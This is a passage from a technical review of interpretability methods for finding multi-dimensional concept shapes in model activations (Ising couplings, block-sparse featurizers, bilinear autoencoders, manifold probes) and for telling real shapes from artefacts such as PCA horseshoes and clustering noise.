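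They compared five ways of turning these counts into a similarity. The best match to the directions came from the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\varphi=\frac{p_{11}p_{00}-p_{10}p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features fire, $p_{10}$ that only the first fires, $p_{01}$ that only the second fires, and $p_{00}$ that neither fires. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the features' overall firing rates.

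Li and colleagues clustered the features once by phi and once by direction, and compared the two sets of groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's phi group from its direction alone. The two tests beat their random baselines by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, although these numbers don't measure how closely the two groupings match.

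The groups were also very large. With two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into dialogue and short messages, and scientific papers. Features that fire in the same 256 tokens often share a subject, which is much broader than a concept like the weekday, so a search for shapes should filter out the effect of shared subjects.

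### Couplings between pairs of features

Bhalla and colleagues try to filter it out with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later used for groups of neurons that fire together. They pass many activations through a trained SAE and record only which features fire, writing $s_i=+1$ if feature $i$ fires and $s_i=-1$ if it doesn't. They then model the probability of a whole firing pattern as

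$$p(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With all other features held fixed, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if feature $i$ firing makes feature $j$ more likely to fire, negative if it makes $j$ less likely to fire, and zero if it makes no difference.

With only two features, the coupling follows directly from the four joint probabilities. The model makes $p_{11}$ and $p_{00}$ proportional to $e^{J+h_1+h_2}$ and $e^{J-h_1-h_2}$, and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ proportional to $e^{-J+h_1-h_2}$ and $e^{-J-h_1+h_2}$. In the ratio of the products, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $Z$ all cancel:

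$$\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}=e^{4J},\qquad J=\frac14\ln\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}.$$

Suppose each of two features fires on 10% of inputs. If they were independent, both would fire on 1%. In a shattered shape, they might fire together on only 0.1%, so $p_{11}=0.001$, $p_{10}=p_{01}=0.099$ and $p_{00}=0.801$, which gives $J\approx-0.63$. Under capture, they might fire together on 8%, so $p_{11}=0.08$, $p_{10}=p_{01}=0.02$ and $p_{00}=0.88$, which gives $J\approx+1.29$.

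With more features, the Ising model can separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose one feature fires on cookery texts, which make up 20% of inputs, another on "butter" and a third on "oven". The "butter" and "oven" features each fire on 40% of cookery texts and 2% of other texts, independently of each other within each group. Across all inputs, they fire together 3.2% of the time, compared with the 0.9% that independence predicts, so a model of these two features alone gives a coupling of about 0.48. Adding the cookery feature reduces this coupling to exactly zero, because the two features are independent within each group.

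This correction works only for influences that the SAE has features for. If no feature fires on cooking, "butter" and "oven" stay spuriously coupled. The model also leaves out how strongly each feature fires, which can carry a lot of information about position on a shape.

### From couplings to pictures

Bhalla and colleagues give the details of the fit for their synthetic data, where the SAEs had 512 features. They couldn't fit the formula directly, because $Z$ is a sum over all $2^{512}$ firing patterns. They maximised the pseudo-likelihood instead, which replaces the probability of the whole pattern with the probability of each feature given all the others:

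$$\Pr(s_i=+1\mid\text{all other features})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-2(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j)\bigr)}.$$

$Z$ cancels out of this expression, leaving a logistic regression for each feature. They fitted these regressions with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, while forcing $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ to be equal. They used a penalty to keep poorly supported couplings small, and set its strength with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of couplings.

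Next, they clustered the features with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose members are more strongly linked to one another than chance would produce. They measured link strength by $|J_{ij}|$, so two features that strongly exclude each other count as closely linked, just like two that fire together. This lets the method find shattered shapes. They then checked whether a few directions account for most of the variation in the weights of each group's features, as they should if the group represents a low-dimensional shape. This check does not distinguish flat shapes from curved ones.

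To see what a group represents, they project the original activations onto the space that its features span and plot the two or three directions of greatest variation. In a comparison on weekdays and colours, this reproduced the known shapes better than plotting the partial reconstructions, as Engels and colleagues had done, or using the feature weights as coordinates. The projection probably does better because it keeps information that the SAE discards when it sets small weights to zero, but it also includes parts of any other shape that overlaps the same space. A person or a language model then has to look at the plot and the texts behind it to decide what varies along the shape.

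On the 48 synthetic shapes, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true shapes when the SAE used about 8 to 16 active features per input, a range that includes the roughly ten that exact capture would need. With fewer active features, different shapes shared features and the blocks were weak. With more, the blocks broke into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues show this in a picture of the coupling matrix but don't say how many of the 48 shapes the clustering recovered, although they had the information to count them.

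### Comparing five measures of similarity

Fitting an Ising model takes much more computation than measuring angles or counting coincidences, so it matters whether it groups features better. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between features in Llama 3.1 8B: overlap in direction, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, the correlation between their strengths, pointwise mutual information (PMI) and the Ising coupling. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two features fire together and how often they would by chance.

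The two-feature examples show what the firing-based measures can detect. Each feature still fires on 10% of inputs, and phi in the table is the correlation.

| Measure | Features exclude each other | Features are independent | Features fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one given the other | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correlation (phi) | −0.10 | 0 | 0.78 |
| PMI | −2.30 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Ising coupling, two features only | −0.63 | 0 | 1.29 |

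Correlation is a poor measure of whether two features exclude each other. If two features each fire on 10% of inputs and never fire together, their correlation (phi) is still only −0.11, and for rarer features it is even closer to zero. PMI and the Ising coupling do capture exclusion, but PMI is calculated for each pair in isolation, so the cookery texts would distort it.

Bhalla and colleagues used three shapes (colours, weekdays and temperature) as ground truth, taking the three features that best represented each. A good measure should give high similarity between features of the same shape and low similarity between features of different shapes. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the shapes most cleanly, while direction and correlation failed.

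Nine features make only 36 pairs, nine of them within a shape. The shapes also come from quite different subjects, which makes this test easier than one with weekdays and months. Conditional probability is much simpler than an Ising model and did about as well, so this comparison doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary. The good result for conditional probability also suggests that the features within each shape mostly fired together, because this measure gives low values both to features that exclude each other and to unrelated rare features. If so, the test provides little evidence about shattered shapes, which are the best reason for using couplings.

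The comparison may also understate how well grouping by direction works. Engels and colleagues linked features through chains of neighbours, so two features on opposite sides of a circle could end up in the same group if others filled the gap. With only three features per shape, most of those links are missing. If Bhalla and colleagues chose the three features as they did in their capture test, where each new direction had to explain what the earlier ones had not, they would have favoured features with different directions. Grouping by direction did find the weekdays in two other models, but it probably misses shapes whose features are further apart.

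### Shapes found in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran the full pipeline on one SAE from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features and an average of 64 active per token. The pipeline recovered shapes for temperature, colours and political bias that they already knew from labelled examples. Each appeared as a separate group of features with a coherent shape.

Bhalla and colleagues also found a shape they hadn't known about, which concerns uncertainty in scientific writing. They interpret position along it as the degree of measurement error or imprecision. The search is meant to find shapes like this, where nobody had to propose the concept first. But the features could also have been grouped simply because they all fire in passages about measurement error. To support their interpretation, someone would have to show that position on the shape tracks the amount of uncertainty in new texts.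 They report no such test, nor any attempt to change the model's output by moving an activation along this shape. They present the result as evidence that the pipeline can generate hypotheses, which seems right.

It is unclear how often the Ising pipeline succeeds. Bhalla and colleagues had labelled examples for nine concepts and name three as recovered. They don't say whether the pipeline missed the other six, which include weekdays and years, or the figure just omits them. They also don't report how many groups the pipeline produced or what share were meaningless. Goodfire claims "clear success" for the pipeline and shows a few more examples, also without counts. Engels and colleagues' figures imply about one recognisable shape for every 500 groups they inspected. Without similar figures for the Ising pipeline, we can't tell whether it needs less human checking than their method.

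Some groups may be false, because features that rarely fire can look mutually exclusive by chance. In this SAE, the average feature fires on one token in 512, so two independent features that each fire this often would fire together about once in 262,000 tokens. In a sample of a million tokens, about 2% of such pairs would never fire together. If all 537 million pairs of features in the SAE behaved this way, nearly 12 million would look mutually exclusive. The penalty on weak couplings should remove most of these, but it would also remove real exclusions with equally little evidence. A larger sample would help with both problems.

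Bhalla and colleagues report the search for only one SAE, so another check would be to repeat it with several. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the feature directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' responses to points on known shapes matched well. A real shape should therefore turn up in more than one SAE.

### Features with more than one role

Clustering works best when a shape's features all fire together or all exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues measure this by averaging the signs of the couplings in a group $G$ of $n$ features:

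$$\rho(G)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

The value of $\rho$ is close to $+1$ in capture and close to $-1$ in shattering. For dilution, suppose the circle from the earlier example, covered by 12 overlapping features, is present in only a small share of inputs. If we calculate the coupling for each pair separately, every feature has a positive coupling with six others and a negative one with five, so $\rho$ is only about 0.09.

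The clustering uses only the size of each coupling, so mixed signs shouldn't matter by themselves. But some pairs of features may fall between overlapping and excluding each other, firing together about as often as chance predicts, and their couplings are close to zero. Near-duplicate features may weaken the links further, because the model can predict a third feature's firing from either of them. Bhalla and colleagues say that capture and shattering produce well-defined groups and dilution does not, and they found dilution in Llama's SAEs.

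Features that belong to several shapes cause another problem. For example, a feature that fires on the last digit of a year might also fire on the same digit in a temperature or an age. It would have couplings to features from all three shapes, but the Louvain algorithm puts each feature in only one group. Either two of the shapes lose a feature, or the shared couplings pull separate shapes into the same group. Better clustering could put a feature in several groups, but it couldn't separate the feature's roles, because the record of firings doesn't show which role the feature had each time it fired.

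For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training unreliable and "a workaround, not a solution", though they consider it the best option until featurizers treat shapes as their basic units. Goodfire has since presented a featurizer meant to recover whole shapes directly, without an Ising model to regroup the pieces.

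## Fitting shapes directly

Goodfire's block-sparse featurizer (BSF) is designed for whole shapes and learns groups of directions from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) presented it and tested it on vision models. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2006, when statisticians were penalising groups of variables together.

### Sparsity over blocks

A BSF gives each concept a block of $b$ directions and rebuilds an activation as

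$$\hat x=\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g.$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$, and the $b$ numbers in $z_g$ locate a point in the flat space they span. With $b=1$, this is an ordinary SAE, except that weights can be negative. Ideally, the weights for an activation would minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of blocks with } z_g\neq 0).$$

Fel and colleagues derive this objective from a simple model of the data. Each block is on with probability $\pi$, its position is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ blurs the sum. The most probable weights minimise the objective with

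$$\lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\Big).$$

The volume of the ball grows as $R^b$, so for large $R$, each extra dimension makes a block more expensive to switch on.

An SAE's sparsity penalty counts every active direction, so the SAE reduces the penalty by approximating each part of a shape with just one direction. A BSF's penalty counts each active block once, wherever the point lies within it. But a BSF also assumes that each shape fits in a flat space of $b$ dimensions, so a curve that winds through ten dimensions needs $b=10$.

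Finding the best combination of blocks is too slow in general, so the three variants approximate it:

- The vanilla BSF computes every $z_g$ with a linear encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest length $\|z_g\|$.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the $k$ longest, but it holds the directions within a block at right angles and uses them for encoding too, with $z_g=\gamma D_g^\top x$ and a single learned scale $\gamma$.
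- The Group Lasso BSF shortens every block by a learned threshold $\theta_g$, replacing $z_g$ with $\max(1-\theta_g/\|z_g\|,\,0)\,z_g$, and adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_g\|z_g\|$ to the loss.

None of the three uses a ReLU, because non-negative weights would confine each block to a wedge of its space. They also choose blocks only by length, so rotating the directions within a block changes nothing, and the individual coordinates have no meaning. Fel and colleagues interpret a block's length as the strength of the concept and its position as the version of the concept. They describe the position along the directions in which the block's output varies most.

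### One block for a circle

Take again the circle of radius 1 that 12 overlapping features or 24 narrow ones could cover. One block with $b=2$ and its two directions along the axes of the plane gives a point at angle $\varphi$ the weights

$$z=(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi),\qquad \|z\|=1.$$

This reconstructs every point exactly. The length is the same around the whole circle, so the block stays on throughout, and the angle gives the position.

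The block penalty also removes the incentive to add more features. An SAE can always lower its penalty on this circle a little by using more features, but one block already reaches the minimum penalty of 1 at every point. If several blocks with perpendicular directions reconstruct a point together, their contributions must still add up to a vector of length 1, so their lengths can't total less than 1.

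Shrinking whole blocks also preserves position. A point at 100 degrees has the weights $(-0.17,\,0.98)$. Shrinking each weight separately by 0.2 gives $(0,\,0.78)$, which moves the point to 90 degrees. Shrinking the length of the whole block by 0.2 gives $(-0.14,\,0.79)$, which stays at 100 degrees.

### Known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on synthetic data made from 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each of the 300,000 training points was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The shapes' embedding dimensions add up to about 237, nearly twice the 128 available, so the shapes were in superposition, unlike the 48 that Bhalla and colleagues used.

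For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block alone reproduced. The three variants averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though they let it use its best features for each shape, up to the shape's number of embedding dimensions. The data follow the formula that BSFs assume, so these scores are evidence that training can find such blocks where they exist, but not that real activations contain them.

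### Curves, lighting and pretzels

The best-understood real example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier work had found that its curve-detecting neurons, and SAE features trained on the same layer, each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. A single Grassmannian block with $b=16$ responded to curves at all orientations.

As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output goes round one loop once, a second loop twice and a third loop three times. These loops account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. A curve and its 180-degree rotation are at the same point on the second loop, which could explain why some neurons respond to both. Fel and colleagues also replaced everything except the first loop with noise of equal energy. The second and third loops then fell to 0.04% of the variance each, so noise doesn't explain them.

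They next trained BSFs on the final layer of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. To look for lighting, they rendered twelve 3D objects with the sun in different positions and ranked the blocks by how closely they tracked the lighting. Across all twelve objects, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another tracked the cast shadow. The search required known lighting values. They don't report the same search with an SAE, so single SAE features might have tracked the lighting nearly as well.

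Blocks detected ImageNet classes better than single SAE features did. With 64 active blocks, their activation maps were about five times as smooth at $b=4$ as at $b=1$. The classification comparison somewhat favours blocks, because Fel and colleagues fitted the best direction within each block for every class, which can't be done with a single feature.

For steering, they used SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held one block at a chosen position during four steps of generation. Changing that position changed how the pretzel was twisted. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a grid to the points that the block produces and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring images look alike, though the axes of the grid have no clear meaning. Their evidence for better steering consists of selected images. They report no measurements of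 image quality or control, and no numerical comparison with SAE steering.

### Choosing the block size

Training doesn't set $b$. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error can't determine the right size either. Fel and colleagues therefore trained 96 configurations of each variant on DINOv3, with $b$ between 1 and 32, and compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation:

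$$L=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(\text{weights})+L(\text{error})+\frac1N L(\text{dictionary}).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the active blocks, and the last is the number needed to describe the dictionary, divided by the $N$ activations it describes. Naming one of 100 blocks takes 6.6 bits, while naming any two of 200 single features takes 14.3. But larger blocks have more weights to describe, so the total is lowest at some intermediate size. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because DINOv3's activations remained almost as useful for classification and segmentation with that much distortion.

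The Grassmannian variant gave the shortest description with $b$ between 2 and 4, and the vanilla variant with $b$ at 1, 2 or 3, depending on the settings. Since $b=1$ is a form of SAE, the vanilla result doesn't fully support the paper's summary that all three variants describe activations more compactly than SAEs. The differences near the optimum were also small, and Fel and colleagues advise against relying on any exact value.

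They then estimated how many dimensions the blocks use by calculating the stable rank, which compares the total variation in a block with the variation along its strongest direction. It averaged about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. In Goodfire's post about the method, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in these vision models have two to four dimensions.

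That figure depends heavily on the measure. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions, was about 10 out of 16 for the vanilla and Grassmannian variants and below 3 for Group Lasso. In the InceptionV1 curve block, for example, the first loop lies in a plane and has 59% of the variance, so the strongest direction has at least 29.5%, and the stable rank can't exceed 3.4. Yet three loops can occupy six dimensions. With $b=3$, a block would have room for the first loop and only part of the second, so a size that is efficient on average can be too small for an individual shape.

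### An independent test

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, Columbia University, 2026) repeated the synthetic test with the Grassmannian variant. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 256 blocks with $b=3$ and $k=4$, which gave the BSF two blocks per shape and the correct number of active shapes. They compared it with an SAE with the same number of parameters, and also tried regrouping the SAE's features afterwards. They had previously tried to regroup the features of vision SAEs using correlations and Ising-style couplings, "without great success".

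| Method | Shapes appear independently | Some shapes tend to appear together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, with the better of two regrouping methods | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The scores are again the average share of a shape's variance recovered. The independent test confirms that BSFs beat SAEs on this kind of data, though the margin is smaller when the SAE features are regrouped. But 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported after choosing the best settings for each variant.

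The main reason seems to be that BSFs also split shapes. Over ten training runs from different random starting points, each shape needed one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach a score of 0.8. Every shape fitted into one block in at least one run, so a single block can capture any of them. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even with exactly one block per shape. With eight active blocks instead of four, every shape split. This is a serious problem for real models, where the right number of active blocks is unknown.

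When two blocks share a shape, they usually cover different directions of it instead of different stretches. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks start learning the same shape at about the same time, then move apart until they are nearly perpendicular. The researchers don't fully understand why. Whenever two overlapping blocks could both be active, their remedy keeps only the longer one. A block that is kept repeatedly can eventually take over the shape permanently. On the data where shapes tend to appear together, the remedy raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

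Sometimes the opposite error occurred, and one three-dimensional block absorbed up to three separate line segments. Such a block could have a stable rank near three without containing any curved shape, which is another reason to be cautious about the dimensions measured in DINOv3. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions should have prevented this, but all four rules tested for choosing among block sizes failed, apparently because a concept that settles in a block of the wrong size early in training rarely moves.

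They also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. BSFs may therefore reduce the amount of regrouping needed, but not eliminate it.

### Features that multiply

Bilinear autoencoders find planes and higher-dimensional subspaces by working with products of coordinates. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) train the autoencoder to rebuild the matrix $xx^\top$, which contains every product of two coordinates of the activation $x$. This matrix has over a million entries for an activation with 1,024 coordinates, so they calculate the error from dot products between features instead of writing the matrix out.

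In a later version, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, combine several squared readings into one feature,

$$f_i(x)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,(w_j\cdot x)^2,$$

and allow only 0.1% of the numbers $C_{ij}$ to differ from zero. Training decides how to distribute them, so some features use more directions than others and nobody has to fix a dimension in advance. With two perpendicular directions and equal weights, the feature is $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$ everywhere on the unit circle. This is the squared length of the corresponding BSF block.

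But this one number doesn't give the position on the circle. Rebuilding $xx^\top$ from it accounts for only half of the matrix's squared size, and the rest depends on $\varphi$. Further features could give the position, but only up to a half turn, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same products. To see the shape, one has to project the original activations onto the feature's directions. Sums of shapes are also difficult, because if $x=m_1+m_2$, the matrix contains the products of $m_1$ with $m_2$ as well as the products within each shape.

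Dooms and colleagues tested this version on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most features well. In one feature, uses of the word "drug" lay between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Combining several directions reduced the reconstruction error, and removing the limit on combinations reduced it further. They take this as evidence of multi-dimensional structure, but more flexible features would usually fit better even without such structure.

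When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, 15–50% of the individual features agreed. The overall space the features spanned had over 90% agreement when the penalties were similar. So the method finds much the same information each time but divides it into features differently. They left testing whether Qwen uses these features to future work.

### Cutting the space into independent parts

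In Huang and Hahn (2025), *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, two researchers at Saarland University treat each subspace as a variable that takes one value at a time. They assume that the whole activation space divides into such subspaces at right angles to one another. Their method rotates the space with a matrix $R$ and cuts the coordinates into $S$ groups. If $h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in group $s$, training minimises

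$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{m\neq n}\mathrm{dist}\big(h_n^{(s)},h_m^{(s)}\big)\qquad\text{subject to } R^\top R=I.$$

Suppose weekdays lie in one plane and months in another. Splitting the space into these two planes gives seven clusters in one and twelve in the other, so every point has close neighbours. A split that combines one direction from each plane can produce up to 84 smaller clusters, so the nearest neighbours are further away.

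Huang and Hahn choose the subspace sizes by starting with small, equal subspaces and merging two whenever knowing the position in one reveals too much about the position in the other. In a synthetic test with 40 features in two groups, represented in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the groups almost perfectly. The features were straight directions, so the test didn't involve curved shapes.

In GPT-2 Small, they replaced the content of one subspace at a time and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. Across five tests on circuits that earlier researchers had worked out, the average concentration was 0.71 (higher is better), compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation. They also report that in models with about two billion parameters, the method distinguished facts given in the prompt from facts memorised in training.

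Assuming that the subspaces are perpendicular severely limits how many there can be. A 768-dimensional space can contain at most 256 perpendicular three-dimensional subspaces, but the DINOv3 dictionaries had between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks in a space of that size. The partition may suit a few broad variables that are always present, such as the previous word, better than thousands of rare concepts.

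### One region at a time

Shafran and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of factor analyzers, which covers a language model's activations with many local regions. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the method chooses one region $c$ for each activation and models it as

$$x=\mu_c+W_c z+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the centre of the region, $W_c$ contains a few directions of variation around it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Several flat regions in a row can follow a curve, but the model has no way to add up two concepts that are present together. If the centres are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, an activation containing both is at $(1,1)$. The method can only average them, which gives at most a point on the line between them, such as $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

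On the 128 synthetic shapes, Fel and colleagues gave this method a score of 0.38. When they kept its learned directions but added regions together instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88. The directions were therefore useful, and the assumption of one region at a time caused much of the failure. But the test uses data built from sums, so it says little about activations that really do fall into separate regions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

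### Starting from a labelled concept

For researchers who already know which concept they are looking for, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, offers a supervised method called the Manifold Probe. It takes activations $x_i$ with known concept values $t_i$, such as years, and learns both a function of the value and a linear readout that predicts it:

$$\min_{f,w,c}\ \sum_i\big(f(t_i)-w\cdot x_i-c\big)^2+\lambda_w\|w\|^2+\lambda_f\int f''(t)^2\,dt.$$

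The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise $f=0$ would be a perfect solution. The last term keeps the function smooth. The probe then fits a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. An ordinary regression for each function $f_k$ finds the direction $u_k$ along which the model encodes it, and the fitted shape is $\sum_k u_k f_k(t)$. Held-out data can indicate how many functions to keep.

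Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. The shape for time allowed linear readouts to separate decades, and the shape for places allowed them to separate many states. Adding points from the time curve to an activation also shifted the release years the model gave.

The probe allows for other concepts but assumes they are independent of the labelled one. If older works in the data are more often books, for example, the fitted time curve could include some of the difference between books and songs. Modell estimates that current large models might require tens of thousands of labelled examples. This makes the probe more useful for checking a shape found by another method than for searching a whole model.

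### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels needed? | Dimension fixed in advance? | Several shapes at once? | Test on known shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizer | No | Yes, one size for all blocks | Yes | 0.93–0.97 (Fel and colleagues); 0.77 (Jerpelea and Ananthram) |
| Bilinear autoencoder | No | No, in the later version | Yes, but with products between shapes | Main experiments use real activations |
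| Independent subspaces | No | No, merging sets the sizes | Yes, one value in each subspace | Recovers groups of straight features |
| Local factor model | No | Yes | No | 0.38; 0.88 when regions are added |
| Manifold Probe | Yes | No | Yes, but it fits only the labelled one | Experiments use real activations |

The evidence for recovering curved shapes from sums without labels is strongest for BSFs, but it comes from synthetic data, and BSFs have mainly been applied to images. The bilinear and subspace methods have been applied to language models, but only fairly small ones. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that blocks are the wrong unit for language and video, where concepts may be hierarchical or develop over time. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has since extended BSFs beyond vision models to models that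 control robots. It compares BSFs with SAEs and traces the behaviours that blocks capture back to the training data.

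## Telling real shapes from artefacts

A search that returns thousands of candidate shapes will include some that look convincing regardless of how the network works. The plotting method, the prompts, the clustering algorithm or a few very large activations can each produce one. A shape can also be real, in that the training text gives the activations that structure, but play no part in the model's calculations.

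### Curves from any ordered data

Most pictures of shapes come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary for neuroscientists, that PCA optimises one statistical property of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

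For example, start at the origin and take four steps of length 1, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This gives the five points (0,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). All the steps are alike, and no plane contains more than three of the points. But the first two principal components place them at

$$(0.97,\,0.44),\ (0.60,\,-0.17),\ (0,\,-0.54),\ (-0.60,\,-0.17),\ (-0.97,\,0.44),$$

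which is a smooth U containing 84% of the variance. Statisticians call this pattern a horseshoe.

Random steps in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random walk has the same appearance. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives its position along component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\Big(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\Big),$$

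where $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the component. If $u=\cos(\pi t/n)$, the second component is proportional to $2u^2-1$, so the first two trace a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed the formula closely, although nothing had guided it. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) found horseshoes in the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives, and showed that they arise when data have a hidden order and only the distances between near neighbours are informative.

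A curve with temperatures or years in the right order is evidence that the model represents nearby values similarly, but not that it has a special curved code for them. Ripples in the third and later dimensions are only weak evidence of such a code, because PCA of ordered data usually produces them.

A closed loop is more informative than an open curve. In the five-point example, neighbours are 1 apart and the two ends are 2 apart, whereas on a ring the first and last points are neighbours. Researchers can check whether the ends are this close by measuring distances in the full activation space, without projection. A suitable baseline for an open curve is a random path with the same distances between neighbours.

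The order of the points around a ring can also be tested. Seven points have 360 possible cyclic orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so seven unrelated points would appear in the correct weekday order in one plot out of 360. But seven points have six principal components, and plotting all 15 pairs of them raises the chance of finding a correct ring to up to about 4%. Twelve months have almost 20 million cyclic orders, so a ring of months in the correct order is very unlikely to be an accident.

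### Templates and averages

The points in these pictures often come from a template. Bhalla and colleagues used 99 sentences of the form "They are 30 years old." for the age shape, and 199 dates for the years. Only one value changes from prompt to prompt, so it causes all the variation between the activations, and PCA will find it. In ordinary text, the same value might account for a tiny part of the variation or follow a different curve. Researchers can check this by fitting the shape on one template and measuring how much variance it explains on other templates and in natural text. Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts provided such a check for the weekdays, and the activations fell into separate clusters.

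Averaging the activations for each value can make a weak effect look clean. Suppose the centres of two classes are 1 apart along the plotted axis, and individual activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 5. Someone guessing the class from a single activation's position on that axis would be right only 54% of the time. But averages of 400 examples per class have a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the plot shows two well-separated points. Plotting individual activations that were not used in the averages would show the overlap.

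A line drawn through the averages may pass through regions where the model has no activations. To test whether their shapes affect the output, Bhalla and colleagues sorted each concept's values into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved an activation along straight segments from one average to the next. The output changed smoothly, which supports the order of the bins but does not show that the model's own activations lie along the segments.

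### Groups found in noise

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data has none. Spectral clustering set to 1,000 groups will produce 1,000 groups, and the Louvain algorithm will divide up a network whose links are random. Louvain searches through so many possible divisions that the best one usually has more links within its groups than we would expect by chance.

Researchers can check whether the groups they find are real by scrambling the data and running the whole search again. Shuffling each feature's firings across tokens preserves how often it fires but destroys its relation to other features. However, a TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of active features per token, which makes features slightly less likely to fire together, and simple shuffling removes this effect too. A better method is to find pairs of tokens where feature A fires only on the first and feature B only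 on the second, then swap the two firings. After many swaps, each feature still has its original firing rate and each token its original number of active features. If the search then finds 220 acceptable groups in the real data and 200 in the scrambled data, most of the 220 are probably noise. Bhalla and colleagues report no such baseline for their search in Llama.

Picking attractive examples afterwards makes this worse. If 1% of meaningless groups looked like smooth shapes, a search through 1,000 such groups would yield about ten. Engels and colleagues found only three recognisable circles among their 1,000 groups in GPT-2. A few selected pictures are therefore weak evidence of how well a method works. Researchers would learn much more by mixing in pictures from scrambled data, asking people to pick out the real shapes without telling them which pictures are which, and reporting the results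 for every picture.

### Very large activations

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have a few extremely large values in their activations. These massive activations help such tokens attract attention from later ones, whatever the text is about. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied them in ten language models and found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

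An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many equally good ways. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $e$ any direction perpendicular to it. The two features

$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\;v\pm\sin\theta\;e$$

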